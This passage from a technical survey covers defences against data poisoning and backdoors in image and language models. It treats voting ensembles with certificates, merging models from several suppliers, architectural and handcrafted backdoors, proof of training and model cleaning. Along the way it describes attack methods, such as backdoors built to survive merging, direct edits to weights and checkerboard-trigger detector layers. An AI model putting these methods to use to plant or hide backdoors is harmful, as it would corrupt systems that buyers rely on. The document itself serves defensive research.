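The proof requires that an unchanged part of the training set always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples before training and fixed the random numbers for each model. They also corrected borrowed code that scaled the pictures using averages from the whole training set, because one poisoned picture could have slightly altered every model.

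An engineer who worries more about contributors than about single pictures can hash the contributor's identity instead. All of one account's pictures then go to the same model, and the certificate is measured in accounts rather than pictures.

### The same answer, not the right one

The certificate guarantees that the poison did not change the answer to a particular input. If that input is a stop sign with a sticker, the ensemble gives it the same label that an ensemble trained on clean data would have given. That label may be wrong, because a sticker can mislead even a clean network, as the yellow square sometimes did in the *BadNets* experiments. Voting therefore protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on models trained without poison, an assumption that Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

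The margin also varies from input to input. A gap of 90 votes on a plain stop sign doesn't imply a gap of 90 on the same sign with a sticker, and the published certificates come from ordinary test pictures. A system that needs protection against triggers therefore has to check the margin on each input it handles. This takes almost no extra computation because the votes have already been counted, and a narrow margin is a good reason to have a person review the input.

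### What it costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given amount of poison is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certificate covering at least that amount. In the table, the median certificate is the number of inserted or removed images at which this share falls to 50%. The training times are totals for one GPU, calculated by multiplying Levine and Feizi's time per model by the number of models.

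| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
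| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each wrong half the time, reach 93% accuracy by voting. Photographs are much harder. The certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so going from 50 to 250 models on CIFAR-10 raised its upper limit from 25 to 125. But the median certificate fell from 9 to 5 because the individual models were weaker and agreed less often.

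By comparison, models trained with resistant settings kept 86.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an easy test trigger did not work on them until about 16 images were poisoned. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but getting a proof that covers 9 images seems to lower accuracy by about 16 points.

To choose k without training several full ensembles, Wang and Feizi suggest training one model on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until its accuracy becomes unacceptable, then dividing the size of the dataset by the smallest number of examples that gave acceptable accuracy. If a sign classifier needs 800 pictures, the 39,209 pictures in the German dataset are enough for 49 models and a certificate of at most 24.

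*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that any method can tolerate in a training set of N is at most proportional to N/n. DPA would reach that limit, up to a constant factor, if its models learned from as little data as possible. If the conjecture is true, larger certificates would have to come mainly from models that need less data.

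### Resistance beyond the certificate

The certificate assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example is enough to corrupt a model, so a vote of sixteen models can be certified against at most eight poisoned examples. Real attacks usually need more than one example to corrupt each model. Wang and Feizi tested this on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a black square as the trigger.

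| Trigger | Poisoned photographs | ASR, one model | ASR, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each part about the same but divides the number of poisoned examples by 16. If an attack needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain percentage, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, most of the models never learn the backdoor. With 32 poisoned photographs, each model was trained on about two. The large square was so easy to learn that 24 poisoned photographs per model were enough for the attack to work.

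The vote was far less accurate than the single model, though. It picked the right one of 1,000 classes for 18.3% of ordinary photographs, compared with 52.5% for the single model. The gap was smaller on the easier task of placing the right class among the top 100 guesses, which the vote did 83.2% of the time and the single model 97.0%.

### Getting more out of the votes

Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each model on an independent random sample of the data, so several models may see the same poisoned example. The resulting certificates hold only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates for their own method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

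*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced planned overlap between the models' training sets. The engineer splits the data into k × d small buckets and sends each bucket to d of k × d models. Each model still sees about 1/k of the data, and one poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models. But the attacker can no longer pick those models one by one. Some of them will already vote against the winner or contain other poison, which wastes part of the attacker's effort. However, training takes d times as long. With k = 50 and d = 32, the engineer trains 1,600 models instead of 50.

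*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) can give a larger certificate from the same models. A simple vote ignores every model that chose neither of the top two labels, so the method adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. In the sign example, the 40 models that voted "warning" now choose between "stop" and "speed limit". If 30 choose "stop", the result is 180 to 70, and the gap supports a certificate of 55 instead of 45.

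The attacker also gains new options, such as pushing "stop" out of the top two or getting "warning" into the run-off. The certificate has to use the option that requires the fewest changed votes. Here, the first would take 67 changed votes. The second would take at least 55 if "warning" did no better against "stop" than "speed limit" does.

Adding the run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the German traffic signs. In some cases, DPA with a run-off beat plain finite aggregation while using about one thirty-second as much training. Clean accuracy can drop slightly.

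### Fewer, sturdier models

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that one poisoned example can change a model's vote. It calculates how many flipped labels it takes to change each model's vote, then finds the set of models that would change the overall result with the fewest flips. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. An attacker has to change three votes even to force a tie, and the standard certificate counts that as three examples. If it takes 20 flipped labels to change each model's vote, the attacker needs at least 60.

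On CIFAR-10 with strong regularisation, ten models withstood 219 flipped labels for half of the correctly classified images, while 1,000 models withstood 173. With weak regularisation, more models helped. The best number of models therefore depends on the training settings, and an engineer who has already chosen resistant settings may need fewer models.

They even certified a single model trained on all the data. For some CIFAR-10 images, its answers provably withstood up to 1,000 flipped labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's method for this kind of attack certified no image beyond 500. Both results cover only attackers who change labels but not images, so they don't apply to an attacker who pastes on stickers. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks but approximate for real ones.

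### Hiding the trigger in noise

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes a limit on the size of the trigger. Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, and RAB extends this method to the training data. It trains 1,000 models, each on a copy of the training set with fresh noise added to every picture. It also derives one fixed noise pattern from a hash of each model's weights and adds that pattern to every input the model classifies. The models then vote on each input, and the noise should mask a faint trigger.

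If the attacker adds a pattern δ to r training pictures, the answer provably stays the same as long as

‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the trigger (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and σ is the strength of the noise. The winning label's share of the votes is at least p_A, and the runner-up's is at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.2, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the limit is 0.256/√r, so the guarantee covers a trigger of size 0.1 in up to six pictures.

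This guarantee rests on a narrower comparison than DPA's. RAB's prediction is the same as it would have been if the training pictures had lacked the trigger pattern but kept any false labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not protect against label flipping.

They tested triggers of size 0.1 that changed one pixel, four pixels or the whole image faintly. The last two columns include only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model.

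| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Correct with trigger | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

These percentages cannot be compared with DPA's, which were measured on images without triggers. A defence that filters out suspicious training examples did better than RAB on the digits, with 57% to 64% correct, but worse on CIFAR-10. It also comes with no proof.

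Stickers are too large for RAB to certify, as they were for the certified detector CBD. A 4-by-4-pixel square can easily have a size of 3.5. Even if all 1,000 models agreed and only one picture were poisoned, RAB's formula would certify a size of only about 0.5 at the noise level used for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 at the level used for MNIST. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly found that adding noise works in theory but has limited effect. DPA's certificate is more useful against an attacker who puts visible triggers in only a few examples.

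### Voting on text

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so changing an early token can change the rest of the answer. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning cannot change any token. Validity means that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, although it may change the wording.

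Validity is easier to certify, because the attacker has to get one chosen token more votes than any other. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for one harmless token, 8 for another and none for a harmful one. Changing three votes puts the second harmless token ahead, but the harmful token needs eight changed votes to win outright, since it has to overtake both. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm computes the fewest changed votes that would let a harmful token win.

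Their largest test used an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2, an open model with about one billion parameters, on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the call to another valid one. That is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the vote was close to unanimous. Despite this agreement, the ensemble chose the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning.

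Certificates for free text are much weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, simple voting could guarantee the first token against one poisoned example for 86–95% of prompts, depending on the model. Against nine, this fell to 10–46%, and a run-off raised it to 42–62%. Even with the run-off, the guaranteed part of an answer averaged about eight tokens against one poisoned example and about one against nine. Guarantees of validity, meaning that the ensemble would not continue a given harmful answer, covered more tokens, averaging 20 to 25 against one poisoned example and 8 or 9 against nine.

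As with images, voting withstood more poisoning in practice than the theory guarantees. When an attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting lowered the attack success rate in all 24 tests. The highest rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Ghitu and Wicker nevertheless list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Their certificates also cover only the prompts they were computed for, and an attacker might write others.

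### The computing bill

DPA doesn't multiply the training work by k, because each model trains on only 1/k of the data. The totals in the earlier table grow mainly because each training run has a fixed startup time. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation further by using narrower networks. Computation grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so they divided the width by √k. Sixteen narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network.

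Every member still has to process every input. Classifying 50,000 photographs took the 16 networks 119 seconds and the single network 15. With larger batches, the times were 78 and 14 seconds. Narrow networks also need less storage, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Ensembles of full-size networks need more. For ImageNette, RAB used 200 copies of a standard network with about 11 million weights each, or roughly 9 gigabytes in total.

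RAB also takes the most computation to train, because each model needs its own noisy copy of the whole training set. Weber and colleagues kept the computation manageable by starting from pre-trained weights and fine-tuning on 0.1% of the data (60 pictures from MNIST and 50 from CIFAR-10). Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count RAB among the defences that require engineers to rework their data processing, training and evaluation, and doubt that teams without security experts will do so.

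For text, the main problem is slow answers. The 500 tool-calling models took less than two hours to train on one GPU, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would shorten this time but wouldn't reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of the computation, which made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

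### When the attacker does the training

All these certificates assume that the attacker can change only the training examples. A malicious trainer can plant the same backdoor in all 250 sign classifiers, or tamper with the program that counts the votes. The buyer would then see 250 models agree that a stop sign with a sticker is a speed-limit sign, and would compute a certificate of about 125, the highest possible.

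A shared starting point can cause the same failure without a dishonest trainer. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models were all fine-tuned from the same OLMo-2 model. If that model had contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all 500 could have inherited it. The certificate would still be correct, because changing a few fine-tuning examples would not change the answer. But it would be useless, because an ensemble fine-tuned on clean data would have the same backdoor. RAB's pre-trained weights carry the same risk.

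Any component that learns from all the data at once also weakens the guarantee. Levine and Feizi's version of DPA for flipped labels first learns visual features from the entire training set without labels, then trains the separate models on those features. With 50 models, this raised accuracy from 70.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.2% to 97.1% on German traffic signs. However, the certificate holds only if the images are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who pastes stickers onto them. To keep the guarantee against such an attacker, the engineer has to learn the features from a separate, trusted collection or give up the extra accuracy.

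Many organisations cannot meet these conditions because they use models trained by others and have no training data to partition. According to Reese and colleagues, this is why the TrojAI programme focused from the start on defences that work on a finished model.

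## Choosing and combining models from several suppliers

An organisation that cannot train its own model may find several suppliers who offer one for the same task. It doesn't need to be sure that any of the models is clean, because it can combine them in a way that weakens each supplier's backdoor. The models can vote on each input, but with two or three suppliers, a single dishonest supplier's model can decide a close vote. The organisation can also merge the models' weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

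### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging takes n models with the same architecture and replaces each weight with its mean across them:

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

Averaging the models' weights generally works only if all the models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network and have moved only a short distance from it. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) define a backdoor vector b as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. If one model in n has the backdoor, the average contains only b/n. The attack success rate rises steeply as the amount of b in a network increases, so shrinking b can disable the backdoor.

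Arora, He and colleagues proposed averaging models as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). They fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They kept one copy clean and planted a different backdoor in each of five others by poisoning 20% of its training data. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | No defence | Averaged with the clean model | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
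|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column is a practical lower limit, since triggers can cause errors even in a clean model. The average of all six models came close to this limit for most triggers, although five of the six had backdoors. The average also had a clean accuracy of 93.0%, slightly better than that of any backdoored model. Leaving out the clean model made little difference, so the buyer doesn't need a trustworthy supplier as long as the backdoors differ.

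The models must have the same architecture and set of labels. Their training data can differ, but the defence then needs more models. When Arora and colleagues averaged the rare-word model with a clean model trained on a different collection of film reviews, the ASR stayed at 99.5%. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, lowered it to 13.1%. Differences in training length can also weaken the defence. A model trained for nine passes through its poisoned data kept an ASR of 67.3% when averaged with a clean model trained for three, probably because longer training had moved its weights further.

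### Backdoors built to survive merging

An attacker who expects the buyer to merge models can prepare for it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested weight averaging against a backdoor designed for merged language models. The attack success rate was 91.67% when the buyer averaged two models, above 87% with three, and 0% with seven. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do better by amplifying the weights that matter most to the backdoor.

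Pawlak and colleagues built a stronger attack of this kind for image models. The attacker subtracts several clean models from a backdoored one, adds up the differences, and keeps only the weights that changed in the same direction every time. This produces a sparser, more resilient backdoor vector. With it, even a simple fixed pattern survived the merging of one backdoored model with nine clean ones. Merging models from ten suppliers therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who has planned for it.

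The same researchers trace the problem to the shared pre-trained network. It is usually public, so an attacker can study its weights, compute a pattern that already fools it, and train the backdoor around that pattern. Every other supplier's model inherits the same weakness, so averaging the models cannot dilute it. Because backdoors of this type also resemble one another, the researchers propose a defence in which the buyer plants a simple white-square backdoor in a model of their own, computes its backdoor vector and subtracts that vector from the merged model. Pawlak and colleagues report that this weakens unknown attacks as well.

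### Switching modules instead of averaging them

Averaging only two models leaves half of each backdoor, which is often enough for it to work. Li and colleagues designed their module-switching defence for this case. It builds a network by taking each module whole from one supplier's model or the other's. They think of a backdoor as a shortcut through modules that learned together to carry the trigger's signal to the output. Two separately trained models rarely have the shortcut in the same place, so alternating between their modules should break both shortcuts.

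A network with two layers and no nonlinear steps shows the reasoning. It computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the pre-trained weights. Fine-tuning changes them by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. If we ignore the product of the two changes, which is usually tiny, the backdoor adds

B = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁

Averaging two models halves both terms of each backdoor, while switching combines the first term of one backdoor with the second term of the other. Li and colleagues proved that the outputs of the two possible switched models are, on average, at least as far from the original models' outputs as the averaged model's outputs are. This is because the averaged model's difference from an original is the mean of the two switched models' differences from it, and the length of a mean cannot exceed the mean of the lengths.

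Distance from a backdoored model suggests that the backdoor is gone, but doesn't prove it. The same algebra implies that the backdoor terms of the two switched models have the same sum as those of the two originals. Switching therefore only redistributes the backdoors, and one of the switched models may be worse than the plain average. The defence depends on finding a good arrangement and then picking the right candidate.

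### Searching for an arrangement

Transformers, the design behind most language models, consist of layers with six main weight modules each. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and so 144 modules. With two suppliers, there are 2¹⁴⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Li and colleagues score each one by

F = −A₁ − A₂ − A₃ − B + D

- A₁ counts neighbouring modules within a layer that come from the same supplier.
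- A₂ counts direct links between consecutive layers that join two modules from the same supplier.
- A₃ does the same for residual connections, which carry signals past intermediate layers. The penalty halves with each additional layer of distance.
- B penalises taking more modules of any type from one supplier than from the other.
- D counts how many different layer patterns the arrangement contains.

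An evolutionary algorithm searches for the arrangement with the highest score. It starts with random arrangements, then repeatedly copies a good one, changes the copy at random, scores it and discards the worst. Two million rounds took 2.6 hours on one desktop processor. The score depends only on the architecture, so the buyer doesn't need to run a model during the search and can reuse the result for any two models with that architecture. Merging the two models then takes 16 seconds, compared with 10 for averaging.

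Three searches with different random seeds agreed on only 10 of the 144 modules, so the defence doesn't rely on a few critical places. But the quality of the search seems to matter. In one comparison, the arrangement from a search that stopped early scored −94.2 and left an ASR of 39.4%, while the one from the full search scored −75.0 and left 12.2%.

### Picking the more robust candidate

The arrangement gives two candidates, because either supplier can take either role. To choose between them, the buyer needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class and follows three steps:

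1. For each class, adjust a random input until the model assigns it to that class. Do this for both original models and for their average.
2. Compare the network's internal representation of each artificial input with its representations of clean examples from other classes. The class with the largest total difference is the suspected target of an attack.
3. Run both candidates on clean examples from the other classes. Keep the candidate whose representations are furthest from the averaged model's representation of the artificial input for the suspected class.

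The first step resembles trigger inversion, but it doesn't look for an unusually small trigger or decide whether the model has a backdoor. If both suppliers were honest, the procedure still returns a usable model. It takes less than a minute.

Li and colleagues tested every pair of four backdoored RoBERTa-large models on film reviews. The table shows the average percentage ASR of each pair's two triggers.

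| Backdoors in the pair | Weight averaging | Selected candidate | Rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, inserted sentence | 31.9 | 22.0 | 31.2 |
| Rare words, synonyms | 62.2 | 40.4 | 72.4 |
| Rare words, sentence structure | 46.5 | 34.1 | 48.5 |
| Inserted sentence, synonyms | 29.2 | 25.8 | 30.3 |
| Inserted sentence, sentence structure | 20.5 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Synonyms, sentence structure | 51.1 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
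| Average | 40.2 | 32.4 | 41.9 |

The selected candidate was the better one in four of the six pairs. Random choice would get three right on average, so the count alone is weak evidence. But the two wrong choices had an ASR only 0.2 and 3.3 points higher than the alternative, while the right ones were between 4.5 and 32 points lower. Picking at random would have given an average ASR of 37.2%, so more than half of the improvement over weight averaging comes from the selection step.

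Clean accuracy was about 96% with either method. An ASR of 32.4% is much lower than the original models' 98.6%, but about one triggered review in three still gets the attacker's label. A clean model's ASR was 8.9%. On two other text datasets, the same six pairs had an average ASR of about 46% and 43% after switching, and 51% after averaging.

The method did better on images. For six pairs of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, switching gave an average ASR of about 14%, compared with 20% for weight averaging and 9.5% for a clean network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, switching also lowered the ASR in all three pairs tested, but clean accuracy was up to four points lower than with averaging.

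Adding a third supplier helps more than using the better merging method. When Li and colleagues combined three film-review models with different backdoors, plain averaging reduced the attack success rate to about 14%, and switching lowered it by at most another half a percentage point.

### What the advantage depends on

Li and colleagues removed the first three scoring rules one at a time and repeated the search for three pairs of models. Removing the rule about consecutive layers raised the attack success rate by 10 to 25 points, and removing the rule about residual connections raised it by 3 to 17. Removing the rule about neighbours within a layer raised it by 4 and 8 points in two pairs but lowered it by 11 in the third, so the value of that rule is uncertain. Cutting the clean examples from 50 per class to 20 made one pair worse and another better, and left the third unchanged.

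The poisoning rate made a bigger difference. The main text experiments poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than most real attackers could manage. Averaged over the same three pairs, the results were:

| Poisoning rate | Weight averaging, ASR | Module switching, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| 10% | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| 1% | 45.4% | 46.4% |

At 1%, switching was slightly better for two pairs and clearly worse for the third, so it no longer had an overall advantage. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, but a buyer worried about lightly poisoned models has little reason to prefer switching.

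An attacker who knows the arrangement can train the backdoor into the modules that the buyer will take from the attacker's model. Li and colleagues simulated this attack and defended against it with arrangements from two other searches. The average ASR was 14.3% with one and 31.5% with the other, compared with 34.5% for weight averaging. Buyers should therefore run their own search with a secret random seed instead of using a published arrangement.

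### When suppliers share a backdoor

If m of n models contain the same backdoor, their average contains (m/n)·b, so a backdoor in two of four models is as strong in the average as a backdoor in one of two.

Li and colleagues tested this with groups of four film-review models. Each group contained two pairs, and both models in a pair had the same backdoor. Weight averaging gave exactly the same ASRs as it had with one model of each kind, so the extra models added no protection. In three such groups, module switching lowered the average ASR from 31.9% to 20.5%, from 62.2% to 55.7%, and from 46.4% to 33.3%. The 55.7% in the second group was still higher than the 40.4% with only one model of each kind.

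They also combined two models that used the same rare words as a trigger but had different target labels. Switching reduced the average ASR from 40.2% to 27.4%, but the ASR for one of the labels rose from 2.4% to 16.0%.

Their experiments omit the worst case for a buyer with two suppliers, in which both models share the same trigger and label. Averaging would not help, since the mean of b and b is b. Switching could help only if the two training runs had stored the backdoor in different modules.

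A backdoor in the shared pre-trained network is even harder to avoid, as it is with voting. Merging averages only the suppliers' changes to that network, so anything they left unchanged remains at full strength. A buyer should ask where each supplier got its base model and data, because three companies that fine-tuned the same download on the same scraped dataset provide little more protection than one.

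### Ranking models by cheap signs

If the suppliers used different architectures, the buyer cannot merge their models and has to choose one. Accuracy does not indicate which model is most robust to backdoors, and architecture is only a weak indicator.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues observed in *TROJANZOO*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, that architectures that extract features better may also pass on trigger patterns more effectively. This is plausible because a network that picks up fine detail can also pick up a small sticker used as a trigger. But they state the finding tentatively, and acting on it would mean choosing a less capable network in the hope that it also misses triggers.

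*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a more precise score. It estimates how easily an attacker could train a program to make a custom trigger for each image. The score is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how the classifier's output responds to changes in the trigger program. It uses networks with random weights, so nobody has to train the classifier first. Across 900 random architectures for CIFAR-10, those with a lower ratio tended to have a higher ASR. The ratio had little connection with accuracy, which was between 80% and 95% for most of the architectures.

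One of the vulnerable architectures found with the score reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training only on clean data. The custom triggers worked on it 81.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% on ResNet-18, a standard design. A buyer could use the score to avoid the most vulnerable designs. But it measures natural weaknesses, and two models with the same architecture get the same score even if only one supplier planted a backdoor.

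Both signs describe how easily someone could attack a design. They don't show whether someone has attacked this particular model, which is what a buyer mainly needs to know, so they are useful at most as a tie-breaker.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Some architectures contain the backdoor themselves. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built one by changing a pooling layer, a standard component that shrinks the network's internal picture of the image. They added a connection from the original image to this layer, along with a detector for a small black-and-white checkerboard. With pixel values x from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the detector computes roughly

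mean[(eˣ − 1)¹⁰] · mean[(e⁻ˣ − 1)¹⁰]

over each 3-by-3 block of pixels. The first factor is large if the block contains white pixels and the second if it contains black ones. An all-white block gives about 2, and a checkerboard gives about 12,400. The layer adds this number to its normal output, so a checkerboard swamps everything the network has computed about the image.

The detector contains no trained weights, so retraining can't remove it. In one test, the researchers discarded all the weights of a backdoored image classifier and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise faces. When an image had the checkerboard in its corner, the new network identified the person as Will Smith, whoever it showed. Retraining completely removed backdoors planted through poisoned data or edited weights. The attack somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary faces.

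Merging changes only the weights, so it wouldn't help if both suppliers had used this architecture. Checking the design is more promising. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a fairly direct path from the input to a late layer to survive retraining. If the detector sits deeper in the network, training scrambles the signal it relies on. A buyer can therefore reject any architecture with such a path. To force a particular label, the attacker also has to treat one output differently from the others, which is easier to spot. Automated tools can look for components whose output always stays within the same narrow bounds.

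People are not very good at this check. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added malicious component. Architectures designed by automated search are especially hard to inspect because they are irregular to begin with. An attacker can also add the component after training, when software converts the model into the form that runs on a particular device. The source code would not show this change, so the buyer has to inspect the converted file as well.

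Scanners help check large numbers of models but raise many alarms. One commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 issues of all kinds in 51,700 models. Some of the issues looked like architectural backdoors, but according to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has shown that anyone could trigger them.

If a model uses a standard architecture, the buyer can build the network from their own trusted code and load only the supplier's weights. This leaves out any extra connections or components in the supplier's version. It doesn't work for a custom architecture, which is a reason to prefer suppliers who use a standard one.

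### Asking for proof of training

A model with a clean architecture can still have a backdoor in its weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin) showed that an attacker can insert one by editing the weights directly, without any poisoned data. The attacker finds neurons that the network barely uses, increases their weights until they respond strongly to the trigger, and connects them to the chosen label. Further adjustments keep fine-tuning from removing the backdoor. Across four image datasets, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

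Hong and colleagues argue that no defence will catch every such edit, because an attacker who knows the defence can make edits that evade it. They recommend that suppliers attach a cryptographic proof of training, which Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss. Such a proof rules out edited weights, can be short and quick to check, and can keep the training data secret. The main drawback is still the supplier's extra computation.

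A reproducible run is a simpler alternative. The supplier hands over the data, code and random numbers, and an independent checker repeats the training and compares the weights. This costs as much as the original training, so it makes little sense for a single buyer, who would end up having trained the model themselves. It makes more sense for a widely used model, where one check can serve thousands of buyers. The checker must use matching hardware and software, because small rounding differences can grow during training. If the checker accepts approximate matches, an attacker may be able to hide a change within the tolerance.

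Spot checks take less computation but are much weaker. Suppose the supplier saves the weights at 100 points during training, and the checker repeats 10 randomly chosen stretches between them. The supplier can edit the weights within a single stretch, so the checker has a 10% chance of catching the edit.

Neither a proof nor a full rerun shows that the training data was clean. If the supplier trained on stop signs labelled "speed limit", the proof is valid and the rerun reproduces the backdoor exactly. But these checks do limit a malicious supplier to poisoning data. Resistant training settings and voting certificates then work again, provided the buyer can specify the training procedure. The check also has to cover any earlier training. If a supplier fine-tuned a downloaded model and proved only the fine-tuning, a backdoor in the download would go unnoticed.

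## Cleaning a model without knowing whether it is backdoored

A buyer who can't get a proof of training or a second model to merge with the first can still try to clean the model. Cleaning changes the weights to disable any backdoor while preserving the model's ordinary behaviour. The usual methods don't require knowing the trigger, or even whether there is one, so a buyer can apply them to every model. Most of these methods need a set of trusted examples, typically 1% to 5% of the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 500 to 2,500 pictures, too few to train an accurate classifier from scratch.

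### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues training on trusted examples alone, in the hope that the model will stop responding to a trigger that no longer appears. But a backdoored sign classifier already labels ordinary stop signs correctly, so training on trusted pictures tends to change its weights very little. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 network on a small trusted set at a deliberately low learning rate. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 98.9% to 92.7%.

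Weight decay makes fine-tuning more effective by shrinking every weight a little at each step. Training on the trusted examples restores the weights those examples depend on, but not the weights that matter only for the trigger.

Pruning deletes parts of a network. Fine-pruning deletes channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions in an image. The buyer runs trusted images through the model, measures how strongly each channel responds, deletes the channels with the weakest responses, and fine-tunes the rest. If the backdoor's trigger is a yellow sticker, a channel that detects the sticker should respond weakly to ordinary signs and so be deleted. The method fails if the backdoor relies on channels that ordinary images also activate.

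Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, on trusted inputs. These inputs contain no trigger, so the student should not learn how the teacher reacts to one. A student trained from scratch would need more data than most buyers have, so neural attention distillation (NAD) starts both networks from the suspect model. It fine-tunes one copy to serve as the teacher, then trains the other to match the teacher's internal activations. If the teacher still has the backdoor, the student can learn it by matching those activations.

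### How much cleaning two points of accuracy will buy

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) compared these methods on the same backdoored networks and stopped each one before it reduced clean accuracy by more than two points. The table averages their results over six attacks per dataset. The percentages in the headings show the amount of trusted data as a share of the training set.

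| Method | ASR, CIFAR-10, 1% | ASR, CIFAR-10, 5% | ASR, ImageNet, 1% | ASR, ImageNet, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 77% | 77% | 61% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 26% | 9% | 23% | 7% |
| Fine-pruning | 68% | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| NAD | 71% | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on a rebuilt trigger (*Neural Cleanse*) | 48% | 43% | 33% | 27% |
| Pivotal tuning | 2% | 2% | 21% | 2% |

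Weight decay, the simplest method, did better than pruning, distillation and even a method that first tries to reconstruct the trigger. The reconstructed triggers were often too different from the real ones to help repair the model.

Pivotal tuning is Lukas and Kerschbaum's own method. It trains a copy of the suspect model to minimise

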